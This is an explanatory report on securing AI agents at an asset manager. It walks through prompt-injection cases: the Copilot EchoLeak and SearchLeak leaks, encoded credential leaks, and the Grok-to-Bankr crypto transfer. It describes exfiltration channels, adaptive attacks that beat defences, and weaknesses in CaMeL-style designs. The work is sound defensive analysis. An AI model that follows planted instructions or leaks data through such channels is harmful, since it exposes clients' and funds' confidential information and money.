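Aim reported the problem in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers largely have to trust Microsoft that nobody exploited it, since the data would have left through Microsoft's own service. Ravia says that, as far as Aim knows, no setting available to customers would have prevented the attack. Aim sold a product to stop such attacks, but Microsoft's fix confirms that the flaw was real.

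The only known data theft using EchoLeak was the researchers' own test, so Reddy and Gujral go too far when they call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a product in use. Willison also lists similar leaks in other companies' products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak stood out because the victim didn't have to click anything or point the assistant to the attacker's text.

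A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a second leak, through the search feature of Copilot's enterprise version. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and the link contained instructions for Copilot. Following them, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the subject line of an email into an image address. Microsoft's software converted such images into harmless text only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the approved list and fetched the attacker's address.

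Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rates the flaw as critical, reports no exploitation and states that Microsoft has fully fixed it. Varonis, which sells data security software, argues that the attack could also have reached files and calendars. Its published example extracted only a subject line, but at an asset manager one such as "Approval to buy $50 million" would be enough to reveal a pending order.

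Better models would have solved only part of either problem. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak, and newer models follow planted instructions much less often. But the other faults were in ordinary software: the link filter, the late conversion of images, and the approved services that fetched other addresses.

### Filtering what goes out

The simplest outbound filter blocks known bad destinations. An attacker can get past it by registering a new domain, and Park notes that well-known or compromised websites also escape standard blocklists. Allowing only approved destinations is much stronger because it blocks new domains by default. But both Copilot leaks got past an approved list through a listed service that would relay a request. Varonis recommends checking every approved domain for this ability. The check is harder when a list approves whole families of addresses, since one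 forgotten service among hundreds is enough to let data out.

Other filters examine what the agent sends. They can recognise a bank account number by its format, but "we are adding to the engineering stake" has no fixed format and could appear in any market commentary. An attacker can also tell the agent to encode the data. Many models refuse to print secrets in a recognisable form, so in another test Unit 42 told its assistant to encode stored credentials, and the assistant leaked them. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. The attacks such a product misses might expose a fund's most important order.

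A firm gets more protection by removing channels through which data can leak than by inspecting them. It can display the agent's answers as plain text, block outside images and let the agent draft emails but not send them, leaving that to a person. Analysts would lose clickable links to sources, though the firm could replace them with links to copies on its own network.

Some outside requests are still necessary, such as those for prices. Ordinary software can build these from a fixed list of stock codes, so the agent has no free text in which to put confidential data. But the agent can still leak information through its choice of code. With 5,000 stocks to choose from, each request can carry about 12 bits (log₂ 5,000). Sending a client's name and account number, 40 characters at six bits each, would take about 20 unusual requests, which monitoring might notice, but a single request is enough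 to reveal which stock the fund is about to buy.

The fund's protection then depends on who receives the request. A large data company that gets thousands of price requests a minute learns little from any one. A broker learns more when a trader's assistant asks it for a volume forecast for a particular stock. Traders already give brokers such hints by telephone, but they choose when to do so, whereas an agent may ask about every stock on the manager's list.

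### Leaks inside the firm

These filters don't help when the person who shouldn't see the information works for the same firm. A private-lending team, for example, may know that a listed company is about to accept a takeover offer, and the firm must keep that from the people who trade the company's shares. Lawyers call such information material non-public information, and the separation between the teams is called an information barrier. Firms also separate clients' records and often keep one fund's manager from seeing another fund's pending orders, because the manager could use them as the thief could.

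An agent can carry information across these barriers even without an attacker. Developers often use a software account that can read everything to copy the firm's documents into a search index, so that the agent can answer questions quickly. If the index doesn't keep each document's access rights, a share trader who asks about the engineering company may get a paragraph from the lending team's takeover memo. Keeping the rights is not enough if they were too broad to begin with. Many firms have confidential files in folders that too many people can open. These files do little harm while nobody knows where to look, but an assistant that searches by meaning can find them in seconds.

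Memory creates a similar problem over a longer period. An agent that helps the lending team on Monday might save a note that the engineering company "expects a change of owner". If it uses the same memory when it helps the share traders on Wednesday, the note may affect its answers even though no trader had access to the memo.

Summaries are harder to control because they are new documents. Only six people might be allowed to open the memo, but the agent's weekly summary for the head of investments carries only the restrictions that the software gives it. If the head of investments forwards the summary to all portfolio managers, the memo's contents can reach them without anyone opening a document they lacked permission to open. To prevent this, the software should give each summary the restrictions of every source it drew on. A summary of many sources may then have almost no permitted readers,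 and staff will press for exceptions.

Even a refusal to answer can leak information. If the agent discusses every engineering company except one, a trader can guess that the firm has confidential information about that company. The agent should answer as it would if the firm didn't have that information, which is possible only if the information never reaches the model.

The most awkward case is when an agent reads the memo and then stages an order. The portfolio manager may approve the purchase for good reasons based on public information, without seeing the memo. After the takeover, the firm's records would show that its software read inside information and then proposed the trade. The firm would struggle to prove that the memo had no influence, because a model's explanation of its decision is not reliable evidence of what caused it. If the firm discovers the leak in time, it may have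 to stop trading the stock and may have to notify clients or regulators.

Leaks between clients can be simpler still. In another of Unit 42's tests, a user asked the investment assistant for someone else's transaction by its number. The assistant returned the record because the tool it used didn't check who owned it. The request contained no trick for a filter to detect, and a more cautious model would have had little reason to refuse. The tool would have had this flaw without any AI, but an agent that accepts questions in plain English makes it easier to find.

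Unit 42 built the assistant to demonstrate weaknesses, so its tests don't show how common those weaknesses are in real products. The assistant also erased its memory after each session, so the tests provide no evidence about notes that pass from one user to another. An asset manager can test for that by planting a distinctive invented fact about a company in a document that only the lending team may read, letting that team's agent work with the document for a week, and then asking the share traders' agent about the company.

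## Limiting what the agent can read and do

Many of the attacks described so far worked because the agent could read or do more than its task required. Access scoping means restricting which data an agent can read, which tools it can call, what values it can pass to them, and how long its access lasts. The systems that hold the data and accept the orders have to enforce these restrictions. A prompt instruction to stay away from other funds is not enough, because an attacker's text may override it.

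### Whose rights the agent uses

Suppose the example fund belongs to a firm that runs 20 funds, and its manager is allowed to see only three of them. The quickest way to connect agents to the OMS is to create one software account that can read all 20 funds and let every employee's agent log in through it. If a junior analyst then asks an agent for another manager's pending orders, the OMS checks the shared account's rights, which cover every fund, and returns the orders. The agent has become a confused deputy without any attack, because it used the firm's authority for someone who lacks it. An attacker whose text reaches any employee's agent can also use that agent to read all 20 funds.

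The software company Solace's documentation, *Secure User-Delegated Tool Access*, describes the usual alternative, in which each user consents once through the other system's login page and the agent's tool calls then run as that user. Each call appears in the log under a real person's name, that person's existing permissions apply, and the firm can cut off one user without affecting the others.

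Delegation reduces the agent's reach from 20 funds to three, but within those three the agent can do everything the manager can. Elastic's *OAuth for MCP clients* says that on its own data platform, a connected application can read and write if the user who authorises the connection can. Elastic suggests authorising the connection from a second user account with fewer permissions. That works, but the firm then has to maintain the extra account and remember whose it is.

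A stricter rule gives the agent only the rights that the user has and the task also needs:

R = U ∩ T

Here U is everything the user may do, T is everything the task requires, and R is what the agent may do. Suppose the manager may read positions and place orders in three funds, and asks how large the engineering stake is in one of them. U covers reading and ordering in all three funds, but T covers only reading positions in one, so R is the right to read positions in that fund. An attacker who takes over the agent during the task can read that fund's positions but can't change anything in it.

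Deciding what belongs in T is the hard part. If the model decides after reading a research note, the note can influence its choice. For example, a planted sentence about an urgent compliance check could lead the model to add the pending orders to T. The firm should fix T for each type of task in advance, or at least before the agent reads anything from outside.

### From the login to a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (version dated 28 July 2026) sets out how an agent gets permission to use a remote system. It builds on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one program access to another without handing over a password.

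In the example fund, the agent's software first calls the OMS without a credential. The OMS rejects the call and replies with an address where the software can find the right login server. The reply can also list the permissions the call needs, which are called scopes in OAuth. The software opens the login page in a browser, and the manager signs in and approves. The login server sends back a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary pass. The software attaches the token to every later request. The model doesn't need the token, so a well-built agent keeps it out of the model's text, where an injected instruction could leak it.

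Anyone who obtains such a token can use it, so the protocol ties each one to a single server. The agent's software must name that server when it requests the token, using an OAuth standard called Resource Indicators. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass on the tokens it receives. If tokens were not tied to one server, the supplier of a market-calendar tool could use the token it receives from the agent to stage orders in the OMS.

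The July version also guards against a dishonest login server that tries to collect a code issued by an honest one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, the agent's software must now check the issuing server's name whenever the response includes it.

However, the Model Context Protocol specification makes all of this optional. Under it, developers also should not use this login process for servers that run on the same computer as the agent and communicate with it directly. These servers take their credentials from the computer's settings, often as a key that works until someone cancels it. A vendor's statement that its product supports MCP therefore doesn't establish how the agent logs in.

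Access tokens should expire quickly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* warns about attackers who find tokens in a program's storage or logs. If a token lasts ten minutes, a thief has at most ten minutes to use it, unless the thief also gets the refresh token, which the software uses to obtain new access tokens without another login. Short lifetimes can also make permission changes take effect sooner. In Elastic's product, a change to a user's permissions generally reaches the connected application only when its token is next renewed.

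Token expiry does not protect against an instruction injected during an open session, because the agent can carry it out with a token that is still valid, and the attacker does not need to steal one. Expiry does help against delayed attacks, such as false notes in the agent's memory, provided the agent's permission to stage orders ends with the task it was granted for.

The token should also identify the agent. If the agent logs in as the manager, the OMS log attributes its orders to the manager, and nobody can later tell them from the manager's own. Salesforce (2026) recommends registering each AI product, such as Claude or ChatGPT, separately to make access easier to control and audit. An asset management firm should go further and register each agent, since three agents built on Claude may need three different sets of rights. OAuth's Token Exchange standard allows one token to name both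 the manager and the agent acting for the manager. MCP's core authorisation rules aren't based on that standard, so a firm that wants such tokens has to ask its OMS vendor for them.

### From a token to one order

A scope usually describes a kind of action. The specification's examples are "files:read" and "files:write", and an OMS might use "positions:read" and "orders:stage", neither of which specifies a fund. AuthZed, which sells authorisation software and would profit from closing the gap, argues that current MCP products leave a gap between checking the token and checking the individual record. Unit 42's investment assistant had the same fault, returning another user's transaction to anyone who supplied its number.

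To close the gap, the OMS has to check the fund and the client on every call. The protocol lets a server vary the required scopes with the details of a request, so an OMS could require a separate scope for each fund. A simpler approach is to stop the model from choosing the fund. When the manager opens a session for one fund, ordinary software can insert that fund's number into every call. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* describes a related method, in which developers write a query in advance and give it to the agent as its tool. If the query returns only one fund's positions, the agent cannot use it to look up another fund.

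The firm also needs a list of permitted tools, because vendors' standard sets are broad. In 2025, Alpaca, which offers trading through APIs, published an MCP server with 43 functions. Eight of them place orders, cancel orders, close positions or exercise options, and an agent that writes research summaries doesn't need any of these. One of the eight closes every position in the portfolio. A call to it doesn't specify a stock or quantity, so the firm can't make it safe by checking those values and can only protect itself by leaving the function off the list.

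A tool's name also doesn't always show how much the tool can do. Alpaca's *Broker MCP Server*, a separate product for brokerage firms, includes a tool called "execute" that can call any operation the server supports, subject to a policy on reading and writing. Approving "execute" by name approves all those operations, so a firm with such a tool has to restrict which operations each call can run.

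The last check applies to the values. For an order, software can require that the fund matches the session and that the share is on the fund's approved list, calculate the quantity itself from the manager's target, and enforce limits on size and price. Another OAuth standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can tie a token to the details of one transaction, such as a payment of a set amount to a named recipient. An OMS vendor could use it to issue a token that permits staging one purchase of a particular share for a particular fund, though it is also missing from MCP's core list.

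### Three agents and one poisoned note

The firm could divide the work of the example fund's single agent among three agents with separate logins and no shared memory.

| | Research reader | Portfolio analyst | Order preparer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | A mailbox and library used only for research | One fund's positions, cash, risk figures and pending orders | The manager's chosen share and target weight, plus the current position and open orders |
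| Cannot read | Holdings, orders, the manager's own email | Research, email, web pages, free-text comments | Research, email, other funds |
| Tools | Open a document, write a summary | Run fixed queries and what-if simulations | Stage an order |
| Permitted values | Documents from the past week | This fund only | This fund, approved shares, a quantity that software calculates |
| Output goes to | The manager's screen, as plain text | The manager's screen, as plain text | The OMS, where the trader must release the order |
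| Token lasts | One hour | One hour | Five minutes, for one order |

The research reader has its own mailbox because the manager's email contains client names and account numbers. The portfolio analyst receives only codes and numbers, since a broker's comment on a rejected order is also text from outside the firm. No agent passes its output to another. The manager reads what the first two produce, then picks a share from a list and enters a target weight for the order preparer.

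Suppose a broker's note contains two hidden instructions. The first is to look up the fund's pending orders and put them in a web address that the attacker controls. The second is to stage a $10 million purchase of shares in a small company that the attacker already holds shares in. In the worst case, the model follows both instructions completely.

| Attacker's aim | One agent with every right | Three agents |
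|---|---|---|
| Learn the pending $20 million order | Succeeds | Fails, because the research reader can't see orders or request web addresses |
| Stage the $10 million purchase | Succeeds, and the order waits for the trader | Fails, because the research reader has no order tool |
| Distort the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds |

With the single agent, the leak could cost the fund about $100,000 on the engineering purchase, by the earlier estimate, and the false order could cost another $250,000 if the trader releases it. With three agents, the attacker can only persuade the manager, which might happen through a summary that recommends the small company. If the manager then enters the company as a target and it is on the approved list, the order preparer would stage a real order for it.

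This result holds however well the model resists injection, so it is worth more than a low attack success rate. But people have to keep the agents apart. A manager in a hurry may paste the research summary into the portfolio-analyst agent's window and ask what it means for the fund, which exposes an agent that can see pending orders to the planted text. That agent has no tool for sending anything out, so it can't leak the orders, but its answer to the manager may be wrong.

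### What brokers let agents do

Retail brokers have published more about their agents' permissions than the institutional vendors have, and their choices differ a good deal.

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that a customer's agent can place trades only in a separate account opened for it, but can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The separate account therefore limits how much the agent can lose but not how much it can reveal, and a customer who gives it $1,000 to trade may also be showing it a $1 million portfolio. By contrast, when it launched a credit card for agents in May, Robinhood (2026) said that by default the agent could use only one virtual card and could not access any other account information.

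The standard connection in Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* lets the agent draft an instruction, which the client must review and submit. In October the broker added Autonomous Trading, which lets the agent place orders by itself in a separate "AI Partition" that the client funds with cash. The partition does not allow short selling, borrowing or penny stocks. Before using Autonomous Trading, the client must complete at least 10 approved trades over two weeks.

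*Using the Public Hosted MCP Server*, a tutorial from the broker Public, tells customers to create a key and paste it into the AI product. The product can then use that one connection to view the balance, cancel an order or buy shares with real money. *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026), which tested seven brokers with funded accounts, reports that Public has since begun offering dedicated accounts for agents. Public doesn't say whether customers can restrict the connection to such an account.

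Alpaca now groups its tools into sets, all on by default, that a user can switch off. Its service for brokerage firms, which hold accounts for many customers, is the closest of these products to an institutional platform. Those firms can test trading and transfers in a practice environment, but the live server is read-only.

| Product | Can read | Can trade in |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | All the customer's accounts | The separate agent account |
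| Interactive Brokers, standard | The authorised account | None; the client submits each order |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Authorised account information | The cash-funded AI Partition |
| Public, hosted server | The customer's brokerage account | The live account |
| Alpaca, individual traders | The account linked to the key | That account, practice or live |
| Alpaca, brokerage firms | Customers' accounts, positions and transfers | None on the live server |

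Interactive Brokers' documents are less clear than the table about how much the agent can read. Inskip found that each authorisation covers one account, but an older Interactive Brokers page, *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, includes linked accounts among the data an agent may see. A customer can settle this by asking the agent to list every account it can find.

The protection a restriction gives depends on where it applies as well as what it forbids. Praissman (2026), in *Talk to Your Portfolio*, shows that an Interactive Brokers client can allow or prohibit individual tools in Claude's settings. Those settings apply only to Claude, and any other AI product the client connects starts with its own. Inskip gives a broker credit only for what the broker itself refuses to do, and an asset manager should judge its vendors the same way.

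Agents that operate a web browser bypass these controls. Interactive Brokers warns that a client who links a browser-based agent gives it full control of the account. An asset manager has the same problem if a trader runs a browser agent on a computer where the OMS is open, because the OMS can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the trader's.

Default settings are also worth checking, since many users never change them. The server from Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, starts with market data and practice trading, and users have to add live trading themselves. According to Inskip, the options broker tastytrade's server connects to the live account unless the user specifies the practice environment, but it also offers a read-only setting and marks every order the agent submits so that the customer can identify it.

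These products apply only partly to asset management. A retail customer owns all the money in the account, so the brokers don't have to keep one client's data from another client's manager. Interactive Brokers doesn't offer Autonomous Trading to organisations. For institutions, SimCorp's description of agents that act within their user's permissions covers U in the formula above. A buyer should ask SimCorp and its competitors how they set T.

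### The Grok and Bankr transfer

In May 2026 an attacker took about $150,000 in cryptocurrency by using the output of one AI system, Grok, as a command to another, Bankr's bot. The AI Incident Database dates the theft to 4 May. Grok is xAI's chatbot and replies to people publicly on X. Bankr's bot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that users request in posts on X, and Bankr had automatically created a wallet linked to Grok's account. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that it was controlled only through Grok's X account.

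The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it into plain English, including the tag that addresses Bankr's bot, and published the answer. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how the bot treated that public post as a command and sent the tokens. BeInCrypto adds that the attacker had first given the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked Bankr's transfer tools, which would mean that a stranger was able to expand the agent's permissions.

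The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says the attacker returned about 80% and that the rest is in dispute. AMBCrypto reports 80% to 88% and notes that official statements hadn't fully confirmed that range. The exact wording of the attack is also uncertain because the original post disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it.

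Grok had permission to post, and Bankr had permission to move money. Bankr accepted a post from Grok's account as proof that the wallet's owner wanted a transfer, even though anyone on X can get Grok to post something. A careful review of either system alone could have missed this failure because it was in the connection between them.

An asset manager could create the same fault by letting a research agent post summaries in the trading chat from which an execution program accepts orders. The execution program should require the manager's own authorisation for each order rather than rely on the name on a chat message.

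The theft would be harder to repeat with shares. A cryptocurrency transfer usually becomes final within seconds or minutes, and no intermediary bank can refuse it, so recovery depended on the attacker returning the tokens. In a share purchase, the fund pays only in return for shares, so an attacker who causes the purchase doesn't receive the cash and has to profit from the price movement instead. However, the fund can't cancel the purchase during the day before settlement, because the trade is already binding.

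An agent that can instruct payments would carry a risk much closer to Bankr's. Inskip considered only brokers whose trading connections can't withdraw money, but notes that Public has a separate service in which agents run strategies unattended, and that its disclosure for that service includes transfers among the actions an agent can take. An asset manager has no reason to let a trading agent make transfers.

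### Harm within the rules and rights that grow

Scoping can't stop a harmful action that the agent has permission to take. If the fund's approved list contains 500 shares and 60 of them are in small companies, an attacker can choose one of the 60. The research reader can misrepresent every document it summarises without exceeding its permissions. In the tests by Choi and colleagues described earlier, 22.2% of forged-data attacks still succeeded against an agent with rules on its tool calls. Tracking which values came from untrusted text deals with some of these cases.

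Permissions also tend to grow. Suppose the research reader one day needs a document outside its library. Under MCP, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope, and the agent's software asks for a new token. The Model Context Protocol specification has the software request the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need again. After n tasks, the agent's rights can therefore approach

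R = U ∩ (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ)

which may be close to everything the user can do. Each step looks reasonable to the manager who approves it. The firm can prevent this at its own login server, by starting every session from the minimum and refusing to issue any token that combines outside text with order staging, no matter who approves the request.

The tools can change without the firm changing its settings. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, an earlier help page, says that agents can place only orders to buy and sell shares the customer owns outright, but Inskip's November test found options and cryptocurrency available as well. All seven brokers in that test had changed their agent products since the end of July. A firm that reviews permissions once a year would miss most of these changes.

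When a client revokes an agent's access at Interactive Brokers, orders that are pending or partly filled stay in place. An asset manager that withdraws an agent's rights has to separately find and cancel any orders the agent already staged.

The people who use the agents will push hardest against narrow rights. On Monday morning, the manager will naturally ask which of the fund's holdings the new research affects. None of the three agents can answer, because the research reader has no access to the holdings and the portfolio analyst has no access to the research. If this happens several times a day, somebody will ask for one agent with the rights of all three.

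The firm can answer this question without such an agent. The research reader summarises every document and labels each summary with the company's stock code, and ordinary software shows the manager only the summaries whose codes match the fund's positions, so no model sees the research and the holdings together. But if the manager asks whether the engineering company's lost contract also weakens the case for a supplier that the fund owns, matching codes won't help, and the manager has to work out the answer from both screens.

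## Keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

With three separate agents, the manager has to carry every conclusion from the research to the orders. A firm that wants software to do this can let one model both read research and stage orders, and try to make that model hard to fool. Or it can assume that someone will fool the model, and build the system so that the model can do little harm when that happens.

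### Defences that leave the design unchanged

The easiest defences to adopt work with an ordinary agent. Developers train the model on examples of planted instructions so that it learns to ignore them. The agent's software can put markers around outside text, or repeat the user's request after it. A filter, usually a small separate model, can scan documents and reject any that seem to contain instructions.

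These defences do very well in tests that reuse a fixed list of known attacks, but much worse against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and revises the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences in this way, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. Some were meant to stop planted instructions, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

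| Defence against planted instructions | Known attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text, or repeating the request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training (a model called MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Filters (four tested) | None given | 71% for one, above 90% for three |

The automated attack on the filters received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. Someone emailing an asset manager would not get that score, but could practise on a copy of a public filter. The human competitors had only limited feedback, but together they beat every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

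Even without added defences, newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks from an extended version of the AgentDojo benchmark against each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 1.5% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. In the Gray Swan competition described earlier, people could adapt their attacks and succeeded against all 13 models at least some of the time.

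### A plan that outside text can't rewrite

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. One plans the work and can call tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. If an instruction hidden in a broker's note takes over the second model, that model may write whatever the attacker wants, but it can't stage an order or send an email.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which specifies the tool calls, their order and any conditions. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs something from a document, the interpreter gives the document to the reading model and stores the answer under a name. The planning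 model has already finished the program and never sees the answer.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that chooses its steps one at a time. FIDES shows the planning model trusted results but replaces each untrusted one with a name, such as "email 1, body". The planning model can pass that name to a tool without reading the text behind it. It can also have the reading model answer a question about the text in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and use the answer to choose the next step.

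In both systems, outside text can still affect which steps run. If a CaMeL program contains the line "if the rating is sell, stage a sale", a false sell rating causes the program to stage a sale. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and shows that a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could lead such an agent to an attacker's website. The agent's plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the attacker didn't have to add one.

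### Labels that ordinary software checks

A fixed plan that includes sending an email can still send the wrong information, or send it to the wrong person. CaMeL and FIDES therefore attach labels to data. The labels record where each value came from, or whether it is trusted, and who may read it. When the system combines two values, the result gets the stricter label:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

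A summary that draws on a broker's note and the fund's pending orders is therefore subject to the same restrictions as the orders. If the plan includes emailing the summary to an analyst who isn't allowed to see the orders, the software blocks the email, whatever the summary contains.

Under a second rule from Costa and colleagues, the software allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and all the values in it come from trusted sources. A firm can relax the rule for particular values, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but accepting untrusted text in the body.

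This protection depends on the software tracking every way one value can affect another. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in CaMeL's tracking. A program might set a public value to "yes" and change it to "no" only if the fund has no pending order. If there is an order, the program skips the change and the value keeps its public label, so anyone who then sees "yes" knows that an order exists. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces a related weakness to Python, whose flexible features make it hard to check a program's information flows before it runs.

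CaMeL's rules also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about the whole job, such as "the agent must get every order it stages either released or cancelled before it finishes". Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the entire program against such requirements before any tool runs. If the program could violate a requirement, the check returns the sequence of steps that would violate it, and the planning model tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

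### Security and usefulness in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After removing cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. With FIDES's separation but no rules on labels, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could still open untrusted text. No attacks succeeded with the rules on. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when they were not under attack.

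| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the rules, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble working with named values. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Some of the loss in banking is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

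Later tests of CaMeL found the same pattern. According to *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, so CaMeL's score may be too low. Garby and colleagues, who also built a competitor, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. With its rules on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.7% with them off, and blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

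Garby and colleagues also separated the attacks that a fixed plan stops from those that need label rules. In about two-thirds of the banking cases (97 of 144), the attack required a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so a program written in advance would not include it. This suggests that an asset manager could start by fixing the plan, which stops many attacks and reduces the agent's usefulness less than the full set of rules does. The firm could then add the full rules for the few tools that can do serious damage.

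Neither measure helps when the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against the system that Garby and colleagues built, and both exploited the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats their system addresses. At an asset manager, the document might be an email in the custodian's name giving new bank details. The firm has to confirm such details through a contact it already has.

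The loss in usefulness shrinks as models improve. On a benchmark of professional tasks that an agent delegates to four others, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The loss is larger for agents that work through a screen. The version that Foerster and colleagues built kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models they tested, which is another reason to connect an agent to the OMS through an API.

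Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that connecting several secure agents can produce an insecure system. They gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL, without label rules. One agent read a database of job applicants in which the researchers had hidden an instruction. A coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request, including the hidden instruction, as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by passing requests and data between agents separately. In the 949-attack test, the average attack success rate fell from 0.2% with individual copies of CaMeL to zero. An asset manager that connects a research agent from one supplier to an order agent from another should ask how the second distinguishes the firm's instructions from the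 text of a broker's note.

### One research note through a fixed plan

The example fund owns 200,000 shares of the engineering company at $50, or 1% of the fund. A broker's note arrives, and the manager asks the agent to adjust the holding if the broker's view has changed. The firm has already written and approved a plan for this kind of request:

1. The software fetches the note from the research mailbox.
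2. The reading model, which has no tools and can't see the fund's holdings, returns a ticker (the stock's short code), a rating and a target price, which is the broker's forecast of the share price.
3. Ordinary software checks the three values.
4. If the rating is "buy", a formula that the manager chose earlier turns the target price into a weight for the fund.
5. The software calculates the quantity from the current position and open orders, and stages the order for the trader to release.

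| Field | What the software accepts | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Ticker | Only the company the manager named | Nothing |
| Rating | Buy, hold or sell | Whether the plan goes on to stage an order |
| Target price | $25 to $100, in whole cents | The size of the order |

Suppose the note contains a hidden instruction to email the fund's pending orders to an outside address and buy a small company's shares. Even if the reading model follows the instruction completely, it can't send an email, and the plan has no step that sends one. If the model returns the small company's ticker, the software rejects the answer and passes the note to a person. The fund number comes from the manager's session, so the note can't change which account is used.

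The allowed answers leave almost no room for a message. Each answer combines one of 7,501 possible prices with one of three ratings, so it can carry about 14.5 bits (log₂ 22,503), less than two characters of ordinary text. Costa and colleagues use the same principle in FIDES, where a label can record how much information a value could carry, and a rule can allow a yes-or-no answer from a source whose sentences it would block. They left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results above don't measure how well it works.

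A false price can do damage without carrying a message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these designs, describes the limit exactly: with a fixed plan, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Suppose the manager's formula is

weight = 0.15 × (target price − current price) / current price

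with a maximum of 5%. The broker's real target is $60, which is 20% above the current price, so the weight is 3%. The fund buys another 2%, or 400,000 shares for $20 million. If the reading model returns $75 instead, the formula gives 7.5%, which the maximum reduces to 5%. The fund then buys 800,000 shares for $40 million.

The false price has the right type, falls within the permitted range and doubles the order. If each trade moves the average price 0.5% against the fund, buying the extra $20 million of shares and selling them again costs about $200,000. The attacker doesn't need a hidden instruction, because changing the printed figure in the note has the same effect, as with the false news described earlier. A typing error by the broker would also have this effect.

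Narrowing the range of accepted prices helps only a little. With a range of $35 to $65, an attacker could still get the fund to buy 700,000 shares, and the software would reject a genuine forecast of $70. The software could also search the visible page for the price the model returned. That would catch a price the model had made up, but not a false price printed in the note or last year's target on the same page. Comparing the price with the broker's target in a licensed data feed is a much better check, but a firm that has such a feed should take the price directly from it and use the note only for the broker's reasoning.

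Strict label rules would block this order because its size depends on a number from outside the firm. To use the plan, the firm has to exempt the target price from those rules, an exception that Garby and colleagues call an endorsement. Because most of the attacker's remaining influence passes through this exception, it should cover only this field in this plan, and the firm should reconsider it whenever someone changes the formula.

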